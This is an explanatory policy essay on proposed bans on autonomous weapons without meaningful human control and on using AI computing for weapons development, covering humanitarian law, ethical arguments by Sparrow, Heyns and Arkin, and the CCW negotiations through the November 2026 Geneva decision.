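# Banning the Use of AI Computing for Weapons Development and for Lethal Force Without Meaningful Human Control

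## What a ban would prohibit

The ban would have two parts. The first would prohibit autonomous weapon systems that lack meaningful human control. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Meaningful human control means that people understand, limit and can stop a weapon's use of force well enough to be accountable for it, though governments and campaigners dispute exactly what this requires. The second part would prohibit using AI computing, including data centers, chips and cloud services, to develop weapons.

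Governments have discussed autonomous weapon systems for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties decide by consensus. Anews reported that in November 2026 the parties agreed in Geneva to continue the talks for another two years, without deciding whether any new rules will be binding.

### Two separate rules

The first prohibition concerns how armed forces use force, and the second concerns what people use computers for. Either could exist without the other.

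Some landmines explode when a truck drives over them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, treats these mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), because the truck sets off the explosion and no person intervenes. The mines contain no AI and can be designed without a data center, so a rule on AI computing would not cover them, though a rule on autonomous weapons could. An officer who aims a cruise missile at one chosen building would not break the rule on autonomous weapons, but the missile's engineers would break the rule on AI computing if they tested its design on rented cloud servers.

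Campaigners have also tended to ask for one rule at a time. Before the Geneva conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the coalition Stop Killer Robots called for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. Their joint statement, which Human Rights Watch (2026) published, contains no demand about data centers or chips. *Stop the Pentagon's Warfare-Powering AI Data Centers*, from the American group Win Without War, opposes Army and Air Force plans to build data centers on military land in six states, and the MoveOn petition of the same name asks Congress to block them. As worded, that demand is broader than a ban on weapons development because it would stop the buildings whatever their computers calculate, and narrower because it would leave the Pentagon free to rent the same capacity from a commercial provider.

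### How an autonomous weapon selects a target

A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar echo, and its software compares the measurements with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that the weapon treats as a target. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person as examples of what a profile might contain. If the measurements match the profile, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, or where and when. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British organization Article 36, proposed using the profile as a building block for the legal definition of these weapons and applying rules to it.

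Much military technology falls outside this description. A remotely operated drone is outside it if the operator makes every decision about targets. So is a drone that steers itself to a target a person chose beforehand, because the ICRC does not count autonomy in navigation alone. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, cites the American LUCAS attack drone, deployed in February 2026, as evidence that the problem is no longer theoretical. But it describes LUCAS as navigating autonomously towards a target, which by itself does not make the drone an autonomous weapon system under the ICRC's definition.

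The definition also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve but do not fire weapons. An example would be software that searches a night's satellite images and gives an officer a ranked list of suspected missile launchers.

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) is the drafting body under the CCW. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system in much the same way as the ICRC, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. When the group was finishing its report in September 2026, its chair stated for the record that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of the purpose of its design, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. A drone with both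 manual and autonomous modes would thus count, even if its maker expected customers to use only the manual one. A system that meets the definition is not necessarily forbidden. Ships already carry close-in defenses that can fire on incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision, and few people propose to scrap them.

### The duties that already apply

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds anyone who uses a weapon, autonomous or not. Three of its duties come up often in this debate.

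Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. A commander who activates a weapon against army troop carriers violates this duty if civilian vehicles in the area could foreseeably trigger the weapon.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Bringing down an occupied apartment block to destroy one supply truck parked beside it would plainly violate this rule.

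Precaution is the duty to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. If two weapons would achieve the objective and only one lets a person stop the strike, the commander may have to choose that one.

An autonomous weapon makes all of these harder to meet because the commander has to make the legal judgment at activation, before anyone knows what will trigger the strike. The ICRC concludes that the judgment must cover every possible strike, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is much easier for a tank, which remains a military object from one hour to the next, than for a civilian bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and families in the afternoon. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) uses a case like the bus to argue that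 autonomous weapons should strike only objects that are military by nature. The judgment is even harder for people, because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded.

### Training a model, running it, and the machines for both

Most current AI consists of models, which are programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer gives the model examples, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process many millions of times. Running the finished model on new data is called inference. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for Congress, notes that training is often the part of building a model that uses the most processing power, or "compute".

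The size of a computing task is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites the report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years for such a run, and ten thousand of these chips at full speed would need a little under four months. Developers of large models therefore depend on data centers, buildings that house thousands of chips with their power supply, cooling and cabling. Cloud services rent out these machines over a network, so customers may never see the computer they use or know which building it is in.

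The main AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many calculations at once and is used for both training and inference. Smaller processors run finished models in phones, laptops and other devices. A finished model is a file, so its owner can copy it from the data center where it was trained to a small chip on another continent.

### One drone, four places

A small drone with an explosive charge could fly to an area of a few square kilometers, circle, and dive onto any vehicle that its software recognizes as a tank. Computing would be used at four points in the drone's life cycle.

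The first is design, in which engineers calculate the airflow over the wings and fly the drone thousands of times in simulation before they build one. The computing prohibition applies to this work if it takes place on machines that the ban covers. The weapons prohibition applies only if its drafters extend it from use to development, as the ICRC proposes for weapons whose target profile represents people. The imagined drone attacks vehicles, so that clause would not apply to it. The GGE on LAWS wants states to test lawful autonomous weapons before deployment, including with realistic simulations, so that users understand what the weapons can and cannot do. A computing ban with no exception for testing would outlaw some of this safety work, which is a problem for anyone who wants both prohibitions.

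Next, developers collect images of tanks, trucks, buses and tractors from many angles and train the recognition software to tell them apart. The computing prohibition applies again, but it would be hard to enforce because the training needs so little computing. Even if it took 10^20 FLOP, a generous estimate for a program that only sorts vehicles, the single chip from the earlier example would finish in about 28 hours, and the developers could do the job on a workstation. They might also start from a model that somebody else trained for traffic cameras, in which case most of the computing took place before anyone had a weapon in mind. The weapons prohibition does not forbid the training itself, but its enforcers would care a great deal about the result, because training shapes much of the target profile, and a drone trained without images of tractors may well strike one.

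The third point is the data center where staff officers plan missions. Software there combines satellite images, intercepted signals and drone video, and proposes areas to search or vehicles to attack. Armies already use this kind of decision support on a large scale. Amnesty International USA cites media reports and official statements that AI tools helped generate targets faster for American strikes on Iran. The United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets there in the first 48 hours. Amnesty adds that much about AI's precise role in those attacks remains unclear.

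Neither prohibition clearly covers this third place. A person approves each target, so the software is not an autonomous weapon system. Planning a strike is using a weapon rather than developing one, so a ban on computing for weapons development would not obviously apply either. A drafter could close the gap by extending the computing prohibition to operating weapons, but that would bring in a vast amount of ordinary military work. The drafter could instead require that the person approving targets exercise real control. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias, and an officer who approves a target every few seconds may be exercising very little control. But requiring real control in these cases would extend the rule beyond autonomous weapons as almost everybody now defines them.

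In the last stage, the drone is in the air, and a small onboard chip runs the recognition model, compares each vehicle with the target profile and triggers the dive. The weapons prohibition applies most directly here. Whether the drone is lawful under it depends on how well the people launching it understood the software, how tightly they limited the area and flight time, and whether they could still call the drone back. The computing prohibition is hard to apply at this stage because there is no data center to inspect or cloud account to close. A rule on chips could cover the sale of the processor to the drone maker, but only if the seller knows who the buyer is and the chip differs in some way from those in consumer devices, which it may not.

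### Why the equipment is hard to single out

Nearly everything in the first three places is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. A GPU that trains a tank recognizer can train a program that reads X-rays the next day, and a data center can serve military and civilian customers at the same time. When Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services facilities in the Gulf, outages in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain spread to banks, payment services, food-delivery apps and transport systems, according to ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026). ICT4Peace argues that civilian life and military power can now depend on the same commercial cloud.

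Sharing of this kind has legal consequences for the other users. Under humanitarian law, a technology company's property starts out as a civilian object. According to the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, particular infrastructure becomes a military objective if a warring party uses it to make an effective contribution to military action and its destruction would offer the other side a definite military advantage. A data center that hosts both targeting software and a hospital's records may meet that test.

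AI computing equipment has both civilian and military uses, which nearly rules out a ban on the equipment itself. The workable alternative is an end-use control, which restricts an item according to what the user will do with it. End-use controls would let hospitals and banks keep using the equipment, but their effectiveness depends on how much the enforcer knows about what customers are doing, and a cloud provider may know little more than how many chips a customer rented and for how long.

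### The decisions a drafter faces

Some governments want to prohibit these uses of AI, some prefer to regulate them, and others hold that existing humanitarian law is adequate. A government that decides on a ban must then choose the instrument. A treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) needs consensus, whereas a state can adopt a statute or a military policy alone but binds only itself.

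A ban must also specify which weapons it forbids. This is difficult because a drone that attacks tanks in an empty desert could have all the same components as one that attacks people in a town. For weapons that remain lawful, the ban must define human control in terms an inspector can check, such as a maximum area or flight time. Someone also has to test whether a supervisor with a stop button actually stops the wrong strikes.

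The computing half of the ban depends on those answers, because "weapons development" cannot be clearly defined until "weapon" is. The drafter must settle which facilities, chips and services the ban covers and which work on them counts, taking into account the simulation and traffic-camera problems. Cloud companies can enforce the ban through contracts that forbid certain uses, or the state can enforce it through building permits, export licenses and duties to check customers. Either way, inspectors will eventually have to determine whether servers are being used to train a model to recognize tanks or traffic.

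## The case for a ban, for regulation and for existing law

Governments have three broad choices on autonomous weapon systems. They can prohibit every system that lacks meaningful human control, prohibit some systems and regulate the rest, or rely on existing humanitarian law.

The proposals for a ban and for regulation overlap. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons but accepted autonomous targeting wherever people keep meaningful control. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would allow the others only where no civilians are present, under human supervision, and with limits on targets, area, duration and number of strikes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in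 *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, preferred to control these weapons through existing law.

Some arguments for a ban would hold even if the weapons never hit the wrong target, while others depend on how well the weapons work or how rival states respond to them. This difference largely determines which arguments also support restricting computing.

### Responsibility for wrongful killings

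In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a military burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it. His main premise is that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, which he considers the least we owe an enemy.

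The programmers of an autonomous weapon may have warned the buyer about its limits. If the weapon also learns from experience, it will make choices they could not predict or control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. An officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, but shells do not choose their targets. Sparrow argued that the more a weapon does choose, the less fair it is to punish the officer who launched it. Nobody can punish the machine itself, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed for what they do.

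Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, used the same comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, armed abducted children in and around Uganda, and he and his lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and so is deploying an incompetent machine.

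Simpson and Müller did accept a smaller gap in responsibility. A flood expected once in 300 years could destroy a bridge built to the required standard and kill people without anyone being to blame. Likewise, a properly built and properly used robot could kill the wrong person without anyone deserving blame. They argue that the moral question is whether the risk falls fairly on the people exposed to it. So although they defend these weapons, they conclude that public authorities have a duty to regulate how they are designed and made.

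In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". This weakens the objection that holding that person responsible is unfair, because the person agreed to it. But Sparrow also held that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know the reasons for the killing, and a minister who accepted responsibility for a thousand unforeseen strikes could not give those reasons.

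Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than his paper's title suggests. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons remain comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. A drone that matches vehicles against a target profile does not act for reasons of its own, so the people who launch it stay responsible. With weapons like this, the difficulty is more in proving who was at fault. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that opaque and unpredictable software would make it hard to hold individual operators or developers accountable.

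### Dignity

Heyns, a former United Nations rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, opposed autonomous weapons even though he granted that they might one day target more accurately than people and save many lives. He argued that an enemy soldier who may lawfully be killed keeps the right to dignity, and that dignity requires people to be treated as individuals. Somebody must therefore consider whether force is necessary in each case. An autonomous weapon applies a general rule that someone wrote before the weapon encountered its target. Heyns compared this to a mandatory death penalty, under which the legislature decides the sentence before the judge hears the case.

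He also thought autonomous weapons would remove the possibility of mercy. In December 1943 a German pilot, Franz Stigler, could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber but escorted it to safety. A machine that fires whenever the law permits would have destroyed the bomber.

The obvious objection is that ordinary weapons are no more respectful, since a gunner who shells a trench does not see the people in it. *Robots and Respect* (2016) responds to a later article in which Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy, and it calls the distinction between these weapons and accepted ones illusory. Heyns conceded that many targets in modern war have no real chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. He required deliberation only at some level of the decision to attack, not before every shot.

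That concession helps Heyns with the case of the gunner, whose commander decided to shell that particular trench that morning. But an officer who releases an autonomous weapon over one defended position for ten minutes may have deliberated just as much. The dignity argument is therefore most convincing against weapons that search for people over a wide area or for a long time. It does not apply to a system that shoots down missiles, and Heyns confined it to force against human beings.

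Campaigners have a practical reason to support the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. If they object only that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers, better sensors could eventually resolve that objection. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends the principle because it is less vulnerable to "technological fixes".

### Unpredictability

The ICRC bases its argument on existing law, which prohibits weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. It reasons that an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand or predict what it will do. It is especially concerned about software that keeps learning after activation. It also worries about swarms, in which many drones react to one another and may behave in ways that nobody programmed.

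Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what "unpredictable" means if states took up the ICRC's recommendations. Simpson and Müller's discussion of medicines suggests one way to define the word. A regulator cannot tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe, but it can set a maximum rate of hallucinations, say one patient in 1,000, and measure the actual rate across many patients. It could test a weapon the same way without understanding how the weapon's software reaches each result.

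Unlike patients taking a malaria drug, enemies try to make a weapon fail. They hack it, feed it false signals and disguise targets, so an error rate from a test range may not hold in battle. If the software keeps learning during an attack, the version that strikes will differ from the one the regulator tested. The ICRC's case for a ban is strong for weapons that learn this way, but weaker for fixed software that attacks warships on the open sea.

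### Arms races, escalation and compliance

Sparrow expected weapons that wait for human approval to lose to faster weapons that do not. Once one state can deploy the faster weapons, he wrote, all the others will have a powerful incentive to follow. Noel Sharkey (2019), a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics, warned that falling prices and easier technology were starting a robot arms race, and that the weapons would probably arrive piecemeal and with little notice. Low prices also make it easier for armed groups to obtain such weapons.

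Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict. The ICRC warns that they could interact in unforeseen ways with other systems, including the enemy's. During a naval standoff, one side's drones might treat a patrol boat's sudden turn as an attack and fire, the other side's defenses might fire back, and both governments might learn of the battle after it had started. Regulation could reduce this risk without a complete ban, for example by requiring a person's approval before a weapon fires on anything other than an incoming missile.

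Opponents of a ban can use the arms-race argument too. If unsupervised weapons win battles, a law-abiding state that gives them up will be vulnerable to one that does not. Arkin thought a ban "seems unenforceable even if enacted", and recalled that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139.

Simpson and Müller answered this kind of pessimism by pointing to the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, which most states accepted. The ICRC adds the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used those weapons widely. These precedents are encouraging, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it. If Sparrow is right about the advantage autonomous weapons offer, they would also matter more to the outcome of a war than landmines and blinding lasers do. Still,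 Simpson and Müller make the good point that it is easier to forgo a weapon one does not have yet than to surrender one the army already relies on.

### Whether machines could obey the law better

Arkin pointed out that human soldiers commit atrocities out of fear, anger and a desire for revenge, and he considered it unrealistic to expect all of them to obey the law in modern war. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure of a target. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. It also need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as people under stress often do. Arkin cited the American warship *Vincennes*'s shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 as a failure believed to have this cause. He argued that if robots could obey humanitarian law better than soldiers do, there might even be a moral duty to use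 them.

This was a prediction. Arkin's laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he expected success "not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. In a later article, Arkin limited his case to high-intensity wars between states and to specialized missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter in a demilitarized zone. Those missions generally involve firing at people, so the ICRC's proposed ban would prohibit weapons designed for them.

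Human Rights Watch replies that machines can't read the subtle cues that reveal a person's intentions. I think a stronger reply is that part of the advantage Arkin claims comes from removing the soldier from danger, which a remotely operated robot does too. Its operator can also wait for the other side to shoot first. Arkin could answer that abuses still happen when people control drones from a distance. That is true, but software that warns the operator or blocks an unlawful shot might prevent some of them without choosing targets itself.

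### Speed and radio jamming

Sparrow opposed autonomous weapons, but he expected that some kinds of combat, especially in the air, would require decisions faster than a person can make them. He also noted that a remotely controlled weapon depends on a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam or destroy.

The argument that weapons must react faster than humans can is persuasive for defense against incoming missiles, but supervised systems like those on ships already meet that need, and the ICRC's proposals would still allow them. Sparrow (2016) also accepted in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than many critics admit.

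Jamming is harder to deal with. A ban would not affect a drone that loses its signal but stays locked onto a tank its operator has already chosen, but it would affect one that looks for a new tank when its operator can no longer call it back. The ICRC would require such a weapon to destroy or disable itself when intervention is impossible. This regulation would prevent an army under heavy jamming from making some useful attacks.

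### Whether existing law is enough

Arkin argued that current law already forbids states from developing or using these weapons until they can show that the weapons meet the requirements of distinction and proportionality. He thought scientists, manufacturers and commanders who break the law should be held accountable under it, so he saw little need for a new treaty.

The ICRC agrees with much of this. Parties to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the ICRC thinks rigorous reviews should already impose many of the limits it proposes. But it objects that states disagree about what the law requires. Reviewers also need to predict a weapon's behavior, and they must repeat the review whenever learning changes how the weapon selects or strikes targets. The history of landmines supports the ICRC. States adopted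 restrictions in 1980, found them insufficient and tightened them in 1996. A large majority then chose to ban anti-personnel mines the following year.

A government that believes existing law already requires these limits gives up little by writing them into a treaty. If it still worries that the wording will become outdated, that is a reason to draft the treaty carefully.

### Which arguments support restrictions on computing

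Sparrow's argument concerns the deployment of weapons. An engineer who trains a recognition model in a data center has not attacked anyone, and her employer knows who she is, so there is no responsibility gap at that stage. The records she keeps may help investigators later. Sparrow's argument also gives no reason to stop engineers from designing a cruise missile that an officer will aim.

The dignity argument also mostly concerns the moment of attack, though Heyns connected it to development. He described developing autonomous weapons as taking the decision to kill people "in advance, in the abstract", and in 2013 he called for national moratoria on development as well as use. His reasoning could justify a rule against writing software that selects people as targets. But it would apply equally to software written on a laptop, so it does not explain why a rule should single out data centers.

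Unpredictability, if anything, is a reason to allow more computing, because engineers need simulations to find out how a weapon behaves.

The arguments about proliferation and arms races are more promising. They concern which weapons exist and how quickly rivals acquire them, so they apply long before an attack. But they support a computing ban only if developers depend on the machines it covers and rival states accept a similar restriction.

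The first premise fails for a small drone that recognizes tanks, since its developers could train the software on a workstation. Noel Sharkey feared an arms race in cheap and easy technology, and a rule on data centers would do the least to stop that kind of race. The premise is more plausible for weapons projects that need thousands of chips, such as training a very large model to coordinate attacks across a whole front. If the second premise is false, a ban would slow only the states that obey it, and their rivals might speed up to exploit the gap.

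The arms-race argument about autonomous weapons supports restricting computing only for those weapons. Someone who wants to ban computing for all weapons needs a separate case for disarmament, and must explain why a state should stop improving weapons that people fully control.

### Defensive, safety and testing work

A computing ban could stop engineers from testing the safety of lawful weapons, improving missile defenses and studying how to defeat an enemy's drones. Arkin urged governments not to "stifle research" before they know whether autonomous systems could protect civilians better than soldiers do. The ICRC's legal reviews also depend on evidence about how a weapon behaves, much of which would have to come from tests.

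Supporters can reply that a ban could exempt this work. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets states keep small quantities of toxic agents for protective research. Inspectors can check those quantities by weighing them, but defensive computing is harder to separate from offensive computing. A simulation that reveals why a drone misses its target also helps its designers make it hit, and software that tracks incoming missiles may be useful for guiding outgoing ones. A broad exemption for defense would let a great deal of ordinary weapons development continue by being labeled defensive.

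A better reply is to limit the computing ban to weapons that are themselves banned. If states prohibit weapons that target people, they can also prohibit the use of covered computing to develop them, and still let engineers test lawful weapons and build missile defenses. Protective research on the prohibited weapons would still need a narrow exception, because an army cannot easily defend itself against drones that its engineers are not allowed to simulate.

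This approach works only for weapons that are unlawful by design. If a weapon's lawfulness depends on how a commander later uses it, the engineers training its software cannot know whether their work is permitted.

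## The international negotiations on autonomous weapons

The CCW's procedures largely explain why more than a decade of talks on autonomous weapons has produced no treaty.

### How states make a CCW protocol

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the subjects they cover. Each protocol binds only the states that have accepted it. The parties last added a protocol in 2003, on explosives left behind after a war.

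To make a new protocol, the parties first agree on a mandate, which defines what a group of experts may work on. The group drafts a text and adopts a report, and the parties then decide whether to turn the text into a protocol. Each of these decisions requires consensus, meaning that no state formally objects. One state can therefore block a protocol at any stage, even if it never intended to join it.

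A state seldom needs to veto a whole text, because delegations usually delete the disputed passages first. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's March meeting, Pakistan's delegate recalled that in 2023 delegates sat until one or two in the morning asking each other what they could live with, and "ended up deleting almost everything from the report". Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session that ran until 3 a.m., at which Russia and the United States objected to references to human control. Reaching Critical Will campaigns for disarmament and so is not neutral, but its account fits Pakistan's.

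Consensus also limits the agenda. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate argued that states should take up a new issue only if the proposal already had consensus, so he opposed separate discussions of explosive weapons in populated areas.

A majority of the parties to the CCW could probably start negotiations over one state's objection, but it might not be able to finish them. Article 8 lets a majority call a conference on a new protocol, and Panama's delegate suggested exploring this option. The CCW has 128 parties, so 65 would be enough. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol the same way the convention was adopted, which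 was by consensus. It is also far from certain that all 66 would want to try, since several of them value the CCW because the major military powers take part.

### From informal meetings to a draft

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and agreed at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016 to set up the Group of Governmental Experts. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer their accountability to machines, but they create no new obligations.

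The group next had to prepare a report for the December 2021 review conference. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* (2021) recounts that the group could not agree on one, so the chair issued a summary of the discussions instead.

The wording of the mandates shows how slowly the work advanced. In 2021 the parties instructed the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Two years later they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" is a deliberately open word that can mean a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Norway's delegate later argued that the change still mattered, because the group now had to produce parts of a particular document rather than just observations about the weapons.

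The 2023 mandate ran for three years, a first for the group according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The mandate called for the group to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. In 2024 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a single draft that he revised as the discussions went on. The version that the GGE on LAWS circulated in December 2025 included the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This let delegations accept a paragraph provisionally without giving up their bargaining power over the rest, but it also meant that one late objection could reopen any part of the text.

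Meanwhile, support for negotiating was growing. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate within the CCW from the rolling text.

The UN General Assembly had also taken up the subject. It decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, which set up consultations in New York the following May. All UN members could attend, including the more than 60 that are not parties to the CCW. The program in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) includes sessions on law, ethics, and security.

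### The 2026 sessions

The group met from March 2 to 6 and again from August 31 to September 4. At the end of the March session, Russia's delegate said it would not be a tragedy if the group made no recommendations to the review conference. Belgium's delegate warned the United Nations meeting that the group risked becoming a "debating club". He said military commanders and arms manufacturers wanted clear rules because they would have to answer for weapons that went wrong.

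In den Bosch circulated a new rolling text on June 5 and a draft report on July 7. The ICRC (2026) singled out the draft's prohibitions and its definition of the weapon as worth keeping. The definition remained, but the prohibitions were weakened.

On September 3, with a day and a half left, In den Bosch presented another revision. He had removed a paragraph, and he explained why in that day's meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria's delegate regretted the deletion and noted that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other issues. Brazil's delegate also regretted it but said later talks could return to the matter.

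The next day In den Bosch asked delegations to "stop the clock" and reconvene at 7:30 in the evening. They adopted the report by consensus that night. The agreed text defines lethal autonomous weapon systems and confirms that humanitarian law applies to them. It requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with that law. It also lists ways to reduce risks at various stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

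In the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a few days later, delegates described what they had lost:

- Ireland's delegate missed the references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and the requirement to repeat a legal review after someone modifies a weapon.
- Norway's delegate regretted the loss of a requirement that a person authorize significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets.
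- The ICRC's delegate pointed out that neither of its proposed prohibitions, on weapons that target people and on unpredictable ones, was in the final text, though both had found broad support in the group.

Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Germany's delegate, who had also wanted more, called the text an excellent result given how far apart the positions were.

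Both views are reasonable. States cannot prohibit or regulate a category of weapon until they agree on what belongs in it, and the United States delegate acknowledged that a definition had "long eluded" the group. But the deleted requirements were among those that would have changed what an engineer or a commander does. The ICRC's delegate similarly criticized the report for mostly restating general principles without turning them into operational guidance.

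Some states also qualified their agreement. Before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate told the United Nations meeting that the word "must" in the text reflected only the obligations each state already had. She added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

The report made two recommendations to the review conference: to endorse the agreed elements, and to decide by consensus how the group should continue.

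### What governments want

Russia is the firmest opponent of new rules. Its delegate told the September preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He accepted that people must control these weapons, but thought each state should choose how.

The United States also opposes new binding rules, according to a March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Its delegate was more accommodating in September, when he asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year, and subgroups on specific legal and technical questions. He also proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to these weapons. The questions he wanted to discuss, such as when a modified weapon needs another legal review, overlapped with those that France's delegate called unfinished, though a request for more time can also be a way to delay.

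In a brief statement, China's delegate supported developing rules for emerging technologies within the CCW and wanted a next mandate that everyone could accept, but took no position on whether the rules should be binding. India's delegate wanted the group to continue deliberating. He warned against stigmatizing new technology, impeding legitimate research, or letting other forums create a parallel set of rules.

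Members of the European Union differed in how strongly they pushed for negotiations. The Austrian and Irish delegates insisted on a mandate to negotiate, and the Irish delegate rejected any simple extension of the old mandate. The French delegate was willing to negotiate but would work with other states on any mandate that could win consensus. The German delegate looked forward to discussing the next mandate but did not specify that it should be for negotiations. Outside the Union, the United Kingdom's delegate preferred to preserve the existing consensus.

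At the same United Nations meeting, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines and South Africa all called for negotiations, but they did not all want the same instrument. Brazil's delegate wanted a binding protocol. Norway's also aimed for binding rules, but with guidelines and practical measures alongside them. Switzerland's delegate was open to combining binding and political commitments. Such a combination could be a useful compromise if some states will accept a prohibition only when the detailed requirements for human control are voluntary.

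The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to begin at once, and its delegate stressed that the old mandate was finished. Stop Killer Robots, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, and argued that some states had used the consensus requirement to block progress.

### The November decision

The parties met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, and the talks ran into the early hours of November 21. According to Anews, the parties gave the experts two more years, in which they may develop an instrument and advise on its legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol.

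The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to a Yeni Şafak report citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS. To diplomats, negotiating an instrument suggests that governments have committed to bargaining over a final agreement, often a treaty, while developing one can mean that experts draft a text before governments make that commitment. RTS also reported that most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed it.

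Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, described the result as a mandate to "elaborate within two years" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The 2021 mandate also used the verb "elaborate", and it led to no instrument. But the parties have now asked for an instrument itself, while the previous mandate asked only for its elements, and this difference matters more than the change of word. The group will therefore have to produce something that resembles a finished text or report that it failed.

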